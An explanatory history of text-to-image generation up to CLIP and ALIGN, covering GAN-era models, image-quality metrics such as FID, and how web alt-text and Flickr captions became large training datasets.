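# Web-scale image-caption pairs and the rise of text-to-image generation in 2021 and 2022

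## What text-to-image generation could do before 2021

Text-to-image programs generate a picture intended to match a written description. The earliest ones arranged existing clip art into collages. From 2015 onwards, researchers instead used neural networks, which compute every pixel of a new image.

For about five years the results stayed modest. The best-known programs of 2020 produced images of 256 by 256 pixels, which were fairly convincing for a single bird but much less so for a kitchen or a street. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021), the paper in which OpenAI described its program DALL-E, listed the usual faults: distorted objects, objects in illogical places, and foregrounds that blended unnaturally into their backgrounds. In August 2022 the company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which members of the public could run themselves almost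 at once.

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA built generators whose faces were, in Zentralwerkstatt's judgement, indistinguishable from photographs. But these generators took no written description, and they depended on carefully prepared collections of images of a single subject. In 2020 there was still no program that could draw almost anything well on request.

Three things may have caused the change: researchers gained access to far more captioned images, they found better methods, and companies spent more on computers. All three happened within two years, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

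### Basic concepts

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training starts with random parameters. The computer runs an example through the network, measures the error with a formula called the loss, works out which way to move each parameter to lower the loss, and moves them all a little. It repeats this for every example in the dataset, often going through the whole dataset hundreds of times. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It rises with the size of the network and the number of examples processed, so it is a reasonable measure of a project's budget.

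An embedding is a list of numbers that a network uses to represent an image or a text. Researchers often compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity. They multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide the sum by the lengths of both lists, treated as arrows in space. The embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Two embeddings that point in the same direction score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

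A token is one item from a fixed list, in text usually a word or part of a word. The transformer, a type of network introduced in 2017, turns each token into an embedding and revises these embeddings layer by layer. Each layer adds to a token's embedding a weighted sum of information from other tokens, giving more relevant tokens larger weights. This weighting is called attention. Transformers that generate text are usually autoregressive, meaning they produce one token at a time, each conditioned on those before it.

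An autoencoder has an encoder network that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder network that rebuilds the image from that code. Training reduces the difference between the original and the copy. Some autoencoders build the code out of tokens from a fixed list, so a transformer can process an image the way it processes a sentence.

Most text-to-image systems before 2021 were generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN also has two networks. The generator G turns random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator D receives an image x and estimates the probability D(x) that it is real. Training alternates between them on a single quantity:

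V = average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated images

Updates to the discriminator raise V and updates to the generator lower it. If the discriminator assigns 0.9 to real images and 0.1 to generated ones, V is about −0.21. If the generated images match the real ones so well that the discriminator can do no better than assign 0.5 to every image, V falls to about −1.39. Training two networks against each other is difficult, and GANs often became unstable or produced the same image over and over.

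### New architectures on small datasets

Researchers relied mainly on two collections of captioned photographs. MS-COCO, which Microsoft released in 2014, shows everyday scenes with several objects in them. It has about 80,000 images for training and 40,000 for testing, and human annotators wrote at least five captions for each image. Caltech-UCSD Birds, or CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. CUB is the easier of the two because every image shows a bird.

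The first modern system was alignDRAW, which Mansimov, Parisotto and colleagues at the University of Toronto introduced in *Generating Images from Captions with Attention* (2015). It extended a relative of the autoencoder that draws an image in steps. At each of 32 steps, alignDRAW weighted the words of the caption by relevance and added a patch to a canvas of 32 by 32 pixels. The images were blurry, so the researchers used a separate GAN to sharpen them.

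They also tested whether the network had memorised its training images. All the school buses described in the training captions were yellow, yet the network could draw recognisable buses in red, green and blue. It also produced a reasonable image for "A stop sign is flying in blue skies", but it drew cats and dogs as much the same animal-like shape. The attention to single words, which gave the paper its title, made little measurable difference. When the network had to pick the right image for a caption out of 100, it ranked the right one first 3.0 per cent of the time with this mechanism and 2.8 per cent without it.

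Reed, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis*, switched to a GAN and generated images of 64 by 64 pixels. An ordinary discriminator checks only whether an image looks real, so a generator can pass with a realistic image that doesn't match the caption. To prevent this, they also showed the discriminator real photographs with the wrong captions and trained it to reject them. To make up for the shortage of text, they trained the generator on averages of two captions' embeddings as well, which served as extra descriptions that nobody had to write. The system drew plausible birds from species that were not in its training data. Its MS-COCO scenes looked promising at a glance, but on closer inspection the baseball players were blobs without clear limbs.

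Higher resolution was the next obstacle. In *StackGAN*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2016) found that adding layers to the earlier GAN to reach 256 by 256 pixels produced nonsensical images. They used two GANs instead. The first generated rough shapes and colours at 64 by 64 pixels, and the second used the caption again to correct that image and add detail at the full size. They, too, had difficulty with the limited number of captioned images, which left large gaps between the caption embeddings used to train the generator. To address this, they gave the generator a random point near the caption's embedding instead of the embedding itself. Without this change, a one-stage version of the network produced nearly the same image for a given caption, whatever random numbers it started from. A follow-up, *StackGAN++* (2017), extended the design to more stages and trained them jointly, which made training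 more stable.

Both versions encoded the whole caption as a single embedding. *AttnGAN* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) also kept an embedding for each word, so that when the network drew a beak, it could give most weight to the words about the beak. It added a separate network that compares regions of the image with words by cosine similarity, and used the resulting score as part of the generator's loss. Local detail improved more than overall structure, and some of the generated birds had several heads, eyes or tails.

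In all such staged designs, the later stages can hardly fix a bad first sketch. To address this, *DM-GAN* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2019) added a memory to the refinement stages, which store information from the words there and retrieve what is relevant to the current sketch. Tao, Tang and colleagues (2020) thought staged images looked like fuzzy shapes with details pasted on, so their *DF-GAN* used a single generator and fed the caption into it at every scale. They also changed the discriminator's loss so that it guided the generator more smoothly towards real images with matching captions. DF-GAN had 19 million parameters, compared with 230 million for AttnGAN.

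Researchers changed the architecture every year or so but kept using the same captioned images. DF-GAN, in 2020, was trained on the same 80,000 or so MS-COCO images as alignDRAW in 2015. Some models used larger collections indirectly. The image half of AttnGAN's matching network, for instance, was first trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a much bigger collection with category labels instead of captions. Memory also limited the models. Both Xu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues stopped at two refinement stages because their graphics processors ran out of it. Ramesh and colleagues later described this work as a search for better modelling assumptions on a fixed dataset, and asked whether the size of the data and models had been the limit.

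### How researchers scored the images

Generated images are hard to score because a caption has countless correct illustrations. The early GAN papers used the Inception Score, which is calculated without the captions, using an image classifier called Inception. The score is high if the classifier confidently assigns each generated image to one category and the images as a whole cover many categories. A set spread evenly and unambiguously over 26 categories would score 26.

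The score that replaced it in most comparisons is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, from a 2017 paper by Martin Heusel and colleagues. It too uses the Inception network, this time to turn images into embeddings of 2,048 numbers. One computes the mean m₁ and the covariance matrix C₁ (how the numbers spread and vary together) for a set of real images, and m₂ and C₂ for a set of generated ones. Then

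FID = |m₁ − m₂|² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better. With a single number per image the formula shrinks to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Suppose that this number has mean 10 and standard deviation 3 in the real images, and mean 12 and standard deviation 2 in the generated ones. The FID is (10 − 12)² + (3 − 2)² = 5. A generator that gets the mean exactly right but draws the same picture every time has a standard deviation of 0 and scores (10 − 10)² + (3 − 0)² = 9. Lack of variety therefore costs points, as it should.

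| System | Image width (pixels) | Inception Score, CUB | Inception Score, MS-COCO | FID, CUB | FID, MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reed and colleagues | 64 | 2.88 | 7.88 | – | – |
| StackGAN, Zhang and colleagues | 256 | 3.70 | 8.45 | – | – |
| AttnGAN, Xu and colleagues | 256 | 4.36 | 25.89 | 23.98 | 35.49 |
| DM-GAN, Zhu and colleagues | 256 | 4.75 | 30.49 | 16.09 | 32.64 |
| DF-GAN, Tao and colleagues | 256 | 5.10 | – | 14.81 | 19.32 |

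The DF-GAN figures come from a later revision of the 2020 paper, one that cites work from 2021. Tao and colleagues deliberately left out the Inception Score on MS-COCO because they had found that some GANs scored much higher on it than the large transformer models of 2021, although the GANs' images were plainly worse. They wrote that FID agreed better with human judgement.

FID also has faults. It compares only means and covariances, so in the one-number example, a generator with half its images at 7 and half at 13 would get a perfect 0 against a bell curve with mean 10 and standard deviation 3. It doesn't measure whether images match their captions, so shuffling the generated images among the captions leaves the score unchanged. Two finite samples of real photographs would score above zero because they are different samples, so comparisons are fair only between sets of the same size, customarily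 30,000 images. The score is also sensitive to fine texture. When Ramesh and colleagues slightly blurred both the real and the generated images, their model went from within two points of the best earlier FID on MS-COCO to about six points ahead of it.

From 2021 the usual measure was zero-shot FID on MS-COCO. A program that has not trained on MS-COCO generates images from MS-COCO captions, and researchers compare them with the real MS-COCO photographs. The GANs in the table had an advantage over such programs because they had trained on tens of thousands of MS-COCO images. Even zero-shot FID favours images that resemble MS-COCO's photographs, so a program with a more polished style can score worse for images that people would prefer.

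To test whether generated images matched their captions, Xu and colleagues used a network to pick the right caption for each image out of 100. On CUB it succeeded 67.82 per cent of the time. But the generator had been trained partly on a loss computed by the same network. When they raised the weight of that loss from 0.1 to 10 in a smaller version of the model, the success rate rose from 16.55 to 63.87 per cent, while the Inception Score rose only from 4.19 to 4.29. The gain may come partly from better images and partly from the generator adapting to this particular network. Tao and colleagues later warned that generators easily fool fixed networks of this kind.

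Researchers also asked people to compare images. Zhang and colleagues had ten users rank images generated from the same captions by StackGAN and by the 2016 system of Reed and colleagues. On MS-COCO, StackGAN's average rank was 1.11 out of 2, so it came first about 89 per cent of the time, although the two systems' Inception Scores were close. OpenAI used a similar vote in 2021 to compare DALL-E with DF-GAN. People can notice things that the formulas miss, but the panels were small, and a win shows only that one system beat a particular rival.

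### Accumulated resources

An accumulated resource is a stock of data or hardware that exists before the method that can make full use of it. For example, manufacturers developed graphics processors for video games, and neural network researchers could later buy them ready-made. Zentralwerkstatt dates the current AI boom to a 2012 paper that combined graphics processors with deep networks and a very large set of photographs from the internet. Progress from such a stock can be sudden because nobody has to spend years building it first, but it can slow down again once researchers have used most of the stock.

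If a new idea is the cause, results should improve on the same data and without a larger budget. The step from AttnGAN to DF-GAN comes close to this. DF-GAN used the same MS-COCO images and a twelfth of the parameters, and FID fell from 35.49 to 19.32. New ideas were still appearing after 2020. Tao and colleagues list XMC-GAN, a GAN from 2021, at 9.30, though it had help from networks that others had trained on outside data. If money is the cause, an existing method should improve when someone pays for a larger network or longer training, with no change in the data. If an accumulated resource is the cause, most of the gain should disappear when researchers keep the method and the training compute but replace the large stock with a small dataset.

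The causes can also depend on one another. A large set of images is of little use without the compute to process it, and a method may show its strength only when trained on a large set. The results of the GAN papers cannot separate these effects, because the papers hardly varied the captioned data. More captioned images were known to exist, though. Mansimov and colleagues noted in the introduction to their 2015 paper that images often come with text, as on web pages and in books, but they trained their network on the 82,783 images of MS-COCO.

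## Where the web's captioned images came from

The captioned images that Mansimov and colleagues mentioned in 2015 were a by-product of ordinary web publishing. People wrote captions for news photographs, titles for holiday pictures and names for products in online shops. Web developers also attached text to images in the page code, where most visitors never saw it.

### Alt text and Common Crawl

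HTML, the language in which developers write web pages, displays an image with a tag like this one:

`<img src="photo17.jpg" alt="Crowd at a concert in Los Angeles">`

In an HTML img tag, the src attribute gives the address of the image file. The alt attribute contains the alt text, which the browser shows if it can't load the image. To collect an image-caption pair, a program only has to find a tag with both attributes, download the image and save it with the alt text.

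The alt attribute was already part of HTML 2.0, the language's first formal standard, in 1995, when some people still used text-only browsers. HTML 4.0 made it compulsory for images in 1997, although browsers still displayed pages that omitted it. In 1999 the World Wide Web Consortium, which maintains web standards, published accessibility guidelines that required a text equivalent for every image. Many governments later based their rules for public websites on such guidelines.

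Screen readers, which read web pages aloud to blind users, speak the alt text in place of the image. Search engines can also use alt text to index a page without analysing the picture, as Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) noted in *LAION-5B*. This gives website owners a commercial reason to write it and to fill it with popular search terms. Online shops often use the product's name.

The quality of alt text varies. *Conceptual 12M* (Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) gives several examples from the web. "Hand holding a fresh mangosteen" is good alt text because it describes the picture. A picture of jellyfish came with a long string of hashtags and search terms, including a sea turtle and two signs of the zodiac, which could mislead a model trained on it. The text for a press photo identified the person in it as the first US president to attend a sumo tournament at a particular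 arena, which is informative but impossible to work out from the image. Much other alt text is useless, such as a file name or the words "alt img".

Most images on the web have no alt text written by a person, but there are many billions of images, so even a small fraction of them is a large number. Much of this text was available in the public archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has copied web pages since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot roughly every month. By 2022, according to Schuhmann and colleagues, a snapshot contained about 3 billion pages and took up about 300 tebibytes. The archive holds the code of the pages, including the alt text and the addresses of the images, but users have to download the images themselves from those addresses.

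### From Flickr to the wider web

The first large collections used descriptions from the photo-sharing site Flickr instead of alt text. In 2011, researchers at Stony Brook University searched Flickr by keyword and assembled SBU Captions, about a million photos with their owners' descriptions.

Yahoo, which then owned Flickr, released a collection a hundred times larger in June 2014. Thomee, Elizalde and colleagues (2015) described it in *YFCC100M*. The collection contains 99.2 million photos that users uploaded between 2004 and 2014, along with their titles, descriptions and tags. All of the photos have Creative Commons licences, which let photographers permit some kinds of reuse in advance. Thomee and colleagues chose such photos because researchers often gathered images without regard to copyright, which made their datasets difficult to share. According to *Large-Scale Deep Learning on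 the YFCC100M Dataset* (2015), the photos came from 578,268 users, an average of about 170 each. One photographer contributed 200,000 street scenes.

Few people write a proper description for each of 170 photos. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI found that many titles in the collection were file names generated by a camera and that some descriptions listed exposure settings. They kept only the 15 million photos with a title or description in natural English. Much of the loss came from text in other languages. An earlier group at Facebook that removed only such text was left with 30 million photos. The remaining text wasn't always helpful. In a random sample, one photo had the caption "plane approaching zrh", which fits if the reader knows the code for Zurich airport, and another photo's caption was a complaint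 about how heavy the camera was.

Google used alt text for its first large public collection. Sharma, Ding and colleagues (2018) built *Conceptual Captions* to train image captioning programs, which do the reverse of text-to-image generation: they take an image and write a description of it, for example for blind users. In a blog post of the same name, Sharma and Soricut (2018) reported that the project started from about a billion English web pages with more than 5 billion candidate images. The web page *Creating Conceptual Captions* from Google AI describes how software then reduced this number:

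1. It discarded more than 65 per cent of the candidates because of the image's size, shape or adult content.
2. It discarded text that was not a plain description, such as hashtags, search keywords and strongly emotional language. Only 3 per cent of the candidates that reached this step passed it.
3. An image classifier assigned labels to each image. If no word in the text matched a label, the software discarded the pair, which happened to about 60 per cent of them.
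4. It replaced or deleted names, since a program can't usually infer them from the pixels. "Crowd at a concert in Los Angeles" became "Crowd at a concert", and a former Miss World became "actor". About 20 per cent of the captions were too short or inconsistent after this, and the software dropped them.
5. It kept only concepts that occurred more than 100 times, which left about 16,000 of them, such as "dog" and "artist".

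Applying the first four percentages to 5 billion images leaves about 17 million pairs. The training set has 3,318,333 pairs, so the fifth step, or another step that Google AI did not list, must have removed about four-fifths of those 17 million. Human raters approved about 90 per cent of the final captions. Pairs showing unusual objects were more likely to fail the third step, because the classifier could confirm only things that it already recognised.

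Sharma and Soricut also compared their data with MS-COCO by training two kinds of captioning network on each dataset and testing them on Flickr photos that were in neither. For both kinds, raters preferred the captions from the networks trained on Conceptual Captions. MS-COCO's captions were more careful, but the web data covered a much wider range of images, which evidently mattered more here.

Changpinyo and colleagues later relaxed the filters to produce Conceptual 12M, which has 12.4 million pairs extracted by May 2020. They accepted more elongated images, allowed up to 256 words of text and no longer required a preposition. They replaced people's names with a placeholder but kept all other names. The word "mangosteen", absent from Conceptual Captions, appeared 212 times in the new set, and "cyberpunk" went from 5 occurrences to 5,247. In a sample of 100 captions, 76.6 per cent were a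 good fit for the image, compared with 90.3 per cent in Conceptual Captions. If the small sample is representative, the looser filters roughly tripled the number of good pairs, from about 3 million to about 9.5 million.

Another group at Google collected text from Wikipedia, where volunteer editors check captions. *WIT* (Srinivasan, Raman and colleagues, 2021) has 37.6 million examples in 108 languages, but only 11.5 million different images. Raters approved 98.5 per cent of a sample. Alt text was the least useful of the texts that Wikipedia attaches to images, because it was usually just the file name. The visible captions were much better, but only about 24 million of the 150 million candidates had one.

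| Collection | Published | Images | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBU Captions | 2011 | about 1 million | Flickr descriptions |
| YFCC100M | 2014 | 99.2 million | Flickr titles, descriptions and tags |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 million | strictly filtered alt text |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12.4 million | loosely filtered alt text |
| WIT | 2021 | 11.5 million | Wikipedia captions, descriptions and alt text |

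The last two became public only in February and March 2021, just after OpenAI announced a model trained on its own set of 400 million pairs.

### Early attempts to learn from captions

Researchers had tried to use the text that accompanies images long before 2021. Radford and colleagues trace the idea to 1999, when Mori and colleagues aimed to improve image search by training a model to predict the nouns and adjectives in documents from the accompanying images.

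Joulin, van der Maaten and colleagues (2015), at Facebook, applied the idea to YFCC100M in *Learning Visual Features from Large Weakly Supervised Data*. They removed the 500 most common words from the titles, captions and hashtags, then trained networks to predict which of the next most common words accompanied each photo. The networks started from random parameters and used no labels written by annotators. The researchers then tested the networks' embeddings by using them to train simple classifiers for other tasks.

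Training AlexNet, a network from 2012, on Flickr text worked about as well as training it on ImageNet's manual labels on several tests. On a set of indoor scenes, accuracy was 53.2 per cent after training on Flickr and 53.8 per cent after training on ImageNet. The gap was wider on flowers, at 69.7 per cent for Flickr and 80.3 per cent for ImageNet. But with GoogLeNet, a newer design, training on ImageNet gave better results on all six classification datasets. Joulin and colleagues suspected that GoogLeNet was too small to learn from data as complicated as Flickr's. AlexNet kept improving as they added photos, up to about 50 million.

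A model that predicts single words can't distinguish "city park" from "Park City". In *Learning Visual N-Grams from Web Data*, Li, Jabri and colleagues (2016) therefore trained a network to predict phrases of up to five words. They used the 30 million photos with English comments and a dictionary of 142,806 phrases. Since the dictionary included the names of many objects, they could also test the network zero-shot on ImageNet. For each image, the network scored the names of all 1,000 categories, and the highest score counted as its answer. It was right 11.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for always giving the same answer.

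Only 326 of the 1,000 category names were in the dictionary. When Li and colleagues restricted the test to those, accuracy rose to 35.2 per cent. Since 35.2 per cent of 326 is about 115, the overall score of 11.5 per cent is roughly what one would expect if the network got nothing right outside its dictionary. The main problem may have been missing vocabulary, more than poor recognition of things people mentioned on Flickr. The network had also started from parameters already trained on ImageNet, so even the 11.5 per cent was not entirely the result of training on Flickr comments.

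Large companies were getting better results with simpler labels. People add hashtags to their photos so that others can find them, so many hashtags name something in the picture. Others, such as #repost, have nothing to do with it, as *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) points out. For *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018), Mahajan and colleagues at Facebook trained networks to predict hashtags on up to 3.5 billion Instagram photos. One network, trained on nearly a billion photos with 1,500 different hashtags and then adapted to ImageNet, reached 84.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, 4.6 percentage points more than the same architecture without the Instagram photos. Google's researchers reported similar gains from JFT-300M, an internal collection of 300 million images with error-prone labels from a list of 18,291 classes.

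These scores aren't directly comparable with the 11.5 per cent of Li and colleagues, whose network had no further training for the test, but they made hashtags and classes look like the better choice. However, a fixed list of labels can express much less than a sentence. The hashtag #cat doesn't distinguish a cat asleep on a sofa from one chasing a bird, and a program that draws pictures from descriptions has to learn such differences.

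### Obstacles before 2021

Captioned images were difficult to collect if they had to be carefully annotated. MS-COCO took more than 20,000 hours of annotators' time, according to Joulin and colleagues. Using text already on the web avoided this work, and by 2018 Google had software that could search 5 billion candidate images. Sharma and Soricut wrote that they could have produced ten times as many pairs by accepting lower quality. Smaller groups lacked Google's copy of the web but could use Common Crawl, from which LAION's volunteers later extracted billions of pairs. Copyright made such collections harder to publish, though LAION and Google avoided redistributing the images by publishing their web addresses instead. The difficulty of collecting captioned images therefore doesn't fully explain the delay.

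Noise was a more serious problem for some purposes. Sharma and colleagues ruled out a set of about 100 million examples from the image-sharing site Pinterest for captioning, because its text often did not describe the images. A captioning program imitates the captions it was trained on, so search keywords in the training data would turn up in its output. Noise did less harm when programs were learning to recognise objects. Joulin and colleagues concluded that cleaning the labels might be unnecessary with enough data, and the Instagram results three years later supported this. Changpinyo and colleagues found that training first on their larger, noisier set improved captioning and image search too. Researchers before 2021 therefore had evidence that scale could make up for a good deal of the noise.

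Compute limited the early work more clearly. Joulin and colleagues trained for at most three weeks on four graphics processors, or 12 processor-weeks. Radford and colleagues put the training of the largest Instagram network at 19 processor-years, about 80 times as much, and on newer processors. University groups could hardly afford that, but Facebook could, and in 2018 it chose to spend the money on training with hashtags. The three studies from 2020 that Radford and colleagues cite as the latest work on learning from captions each used only 100,000 to 200,000 images and a few days of processor time.

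The large companies most likely didn't spend more on captions because the early results weren't encouraging. In 2020 the best system scored 88.4 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 11.5 per cent for an early system that learned from natural language. Radford and colleagues thought this gap was probably why the approach remained rare. They were guessing at other people's motives, but the guess is consistent with the fact that by 2018 Google and Facebook each had the images and processors for a much larger attempt.

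This explanation applies mainly to image recognition. The hashtag experiments did not show that a generator from 2018 could have made good use of 100 million noisy captions, and none of the collections in the table was built mainly for image generation. Researchers working on generation also had a practical reason to stay with MS-COCO, because a GAN trained on millions of additional images would not have been comparable with earlier models.

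## How CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images

In January 2021 OpenAI published CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model that calculates how well an image and a text match. It learned to do this from 400 million image-caption pairs, about 30 times as many as in Conceptual 12M. OpenAI presented CLIP as a system for recognising images, and it can't generate them itself, but within days hobbyists were using its scores to steer image generators.

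### OpenAI's collection

Radford and colleagues decided that MS-COCO and the usable part of YFCC100M were too small, so they built a new collection from a list of 500,000 search queries. The list began with every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. They added the titles of frequently searched Wikipedia articles and pairs of words that appear together much more often than expected by chance. Finally, they included any missing concepts from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning.

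They then searched for pairs whose text contained one of these queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query, which stopped common subjects from crowding out rare ones. The limit probably affected only a small share of the 500,000 queries. If each of the 400 million pairs counts towards a single query, at most 20,000 queries can have reached the limit.

OpenAI called the collection WIT, for WebImageText. It is unrelated to Google's Wikipedia collection of the same name. OpenAI released CLIP's code and trained parameters but not the pairs, and the paper says only that they came from "a variety of publicly available sources on the Internet". Researchers who wanted to know why CLIP worked therefore had to guess what was in the training data, its most important component, or rebuild the

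collection.

### Training on a table of similarities

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder that turns an image into an embedding and a text encoder that turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. OpenAI trained eight versions. For the image encoder, five used a ResNet, a standard design for image recognition since 2015, and three used a Vision Transformer, a design from 2020 that cuts an image into square patches and processes them like the tokens of a sentence. The text encoder was always a transformer that could read up to 76 tokens.

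One step of training goes as follows:

1. The computer takes a batch of 32,768 pairs.
2. The encoders compute an embedding for every image and every caption in the batch.
3. The computer calculates the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. This gives a table with 32,768 rows and 32,768 columns, or more than a billion entries. The true pairs lie on the diagonal, and everything else counts as a mismatch.
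4. It converts the similarities into probabilities and calculates the loss.
5. It adjusts both encoders to lower the loss, which moves true pairs closer together and mismatched pairs further apart.

Let s(i, j) be the similarity of image i and caption j, N the number of pairs in the batch, and τ a positive number called the temperature. The loss for choosing the right caption for each image is

L₁ = −(1/N) × sum over i of log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / sum over j of exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

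The loss for choosing the right image for each caption, L₂, is the same as L₁ except that s(j, i) replaces s(i, j) in the lower sum, so the sum runs down a column of the table instead of along a row. CLIP's loss is the average, (L₁ + L₂)/2, which is a symmetric cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy is the usual loss for choosing one answer from a list, and it is symmetric here because the list contains captions in L₁ and images in L₂.

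A batch of three invented pairs might produce this table:

| | "a red bus" | "two dogs on a beach" | "a bowl of soup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the bus | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Photo of the dogs | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Photo of the soup | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

With a temperature of 0.07, the first row gives exp(0.3/0.07) ≈ 72.7 for the right caption and exp(0.1/0.07) ≈ 4.2 for each of the wrong ones. The right caption has a probability of 72.7 / (72.7 + 4.2 + 4.2) ≈ 0.90, and the loss for this row is −log 0.90, or about 0.11.

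Cosine similarities can't exceed 1, so without the temperature the differences between them would be too small to matter. In the example, the right caption would get a probability of only 0.38. A full batch needs an even lower temperature. If one caption has a similarity of 0.3 and 32,767 others have 0.1, the right one gets a probability of about 0.0005 at a temperature of 0.07, but more than 0.9999 at 0.01. Radford and colleagues started at 0.07 and let training adjust the temperature along with the model's weights. They didn't let it fall below 0.01 because lower values made training unstable.

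The method treats every pairing of an image with another image's caption as wrong, even if the batch contains two photos of dogs on beaches and either caption would suit both. With 400 million varied pairs, these overlaps are uncommon enough not to spoil the training.

Each version of CLIP went through the whole collection 32 times, or 12.8 billion pairs in about 390,000 steps. The largest ResNet version took 18 days to train on 592 NVIDIA V100 data-centre graphics processors. The largest Vision Transformer took 12 days on 256 V100s and gave better results, especially after one more pass through the data with larger images.

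In processor time, that is about 29 years for the ResNet and 8.4 years for the Vision Transformer. Facebook's largest Instagram hashtag network had taken 19 years in 2018. Processor-years on different chips aren't strictly comparable, and OpenAI also trained seven other versions and ran many experiments. Still, Facebook had used a similar amount of computing on a single network three years earlier, so CLIP didn't depend on an unprecedented amount.

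### Matching instead of writing captions

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI first trained a transformer to predict each image's caption word by word. A simpler network that predicted only which words occurred in the caption, ignoring their order, learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times faster. Such an unordered collection is called a bag of words, and Joulin and colleagues had used the same idea on Flickr photos. When Radford and colleagues kept the bag of words but trained the network to match captions to images instead of predicting the words, it learned another four times faster.

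The likely reason is that much of a caption is unpredictable. The caption for a photo of a dog may mention the dog's name, its breed or the holiday on which someone took the picture. A network that has to produce the exact words is penalised for failing to predict such details, while one that matches captions to images only has to score the right caption higher than the others in the batch.

The two factors multiply to twelve. If they held at full scale, training the best version of CLIP to write captions would have taken about 100 processor-years instead of 8.4. Nobody tested that; the comparison used only one of the smaller image encoders. Vision Transformers also needed about a third of the compute that CLIP's ResNets needed for the same performance.

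Few of CLIP's methods were OpenAI's own. Radford and colleagues wrote that learning to see from text was "not at all a new idea". They traced the loss function to a 2016 paper by Kihyuk Sohn. In 2020, Yuhao Zhang and colleagues had applied it to medical images and their descriptions in ConVIRT, and Radford and colleagues described CLIP as a simplified version of that system. They left out an extra layer and a step that picked single sentences from longer texts, and they started both encoders from random parameters because they had enough data to do so. ConVIRT was among the 2020 studies that had used at most 200,000 images, while CLIP used 400 million.

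### What CLIP could recognise

CLIP can sort images into categories without further training. It embeds the name of each category and picks the one whose embedding is closest to that of the image. Single-word names are sometimes ambiguous, since "crane" can be a bird or a machine and "boxer" a dog or an athlete. They also differ from the web captions CLIP learned from, which are rarely one word long. Writing "A photo of a crane." instead of "crane" raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 such phrases for each category added another 3.5.

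With these phrases, the best version of CLIP reached 76.2 per cent zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, which had trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photos. Li and colleagues had reached 11.5 per cent in 2016, but Radford and colleagues warned against comparing the methods on these scores. By their estimate, CLIP had ten times as much data as the 2016 model, needed almost 100 times as much compute for each prediction, and had probably used over 1,000 times as much for training. It also used transformers, which didn't exist in 2016.

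In one closer comparison, they trained a small version of CLIP on YFCC100M, the collection that Li and colleagues had used. It matched the 11.5 per cent within a day on a single V100, without the head start of a network already trained on ImageNet. With newer methods and hardware, the old result thus took little computing time. The test doesn't show how much better CLIP could have done with Flickr photos alone, so it doesn't measure the value of the larger collection.

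CLIP was weak at counting objects, estimating the distance to the nearest car and specialised tasks such as finding tumours in tissue samples. Web captions seldom give distances or exact numbers. But CLIP worked well across different kinds of picture. Networks trained on ImageNet lose much of their accuracy on sketches and other images unlike their training photos, and CLIP reduced that loss by up to 75 per cent. CLIP would later be used to judge drawings and paintings, so this was more useful than slightly higher accuracy on photographs.

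### ALIGN and the value of selection

Google published a similar system, ALIGN, a month after CLIP. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021) described it in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*. It has two encoders and the same kind of loss as CLIP. The researchers collected alt text without a list of queries, using the Conceptual Captions method but skipping most of the cleaning, and ended up with 1.8 billion pairs.

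The remaining filters were simple. The image filters removed pornography, pictures less than about 200 pixels across, very elongated pictures, and any picture that appeared with more than 1,000 different alt texts. The text filters removed any text shared by more than ten images, such as "alt_img", and any text that contained very rare words or had fewer than 3 or more than 20 words. A lot of useless text still got through, including "file london barge race 2 jpg".

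| | CLIP | ALIGN |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 400 million | 1.8 billion |
| Selection | 500,000 queries with a limit for each | simple filters |
| Batch size | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Hardware | 256 V100 processors | 1,024 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips |
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 76.2% | 76.4% |
| Right photo ranked first for a caption, MS-COCO | 37.8% | 45.6% |

ALIGN had about 800 million parameters, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023). CLIP and ALIGN used different encoders as well as different data, so comparing their scores can't show whether OpenAI's data selection was worth the effort. However, Jia and colleagues trained the same mid-sized network on several sets of pairs. The first column below shows how often a test photo's nearest ImageNet training photo, judged by embeddings, belonged to the same category. The second shows how often the network ranked the right MS-COCO photo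 first for a caption.

| Training data | ImageNet, nearest photo | MS-COCO, right photo first |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions, 3 million | 48.7% | 15.5% |
| ALIGN, 3 million | 41.3% | 6.3% |
| ALIGN, 6 million | 47.9% | 11.9% |
| ALIGN, 12 million | 51.4% | 17.5% |
| ALIGN, about 180 million | 68.8% | 39.2% |
| ALIGN, 1.8 billion | 69.3% | 41.7% |

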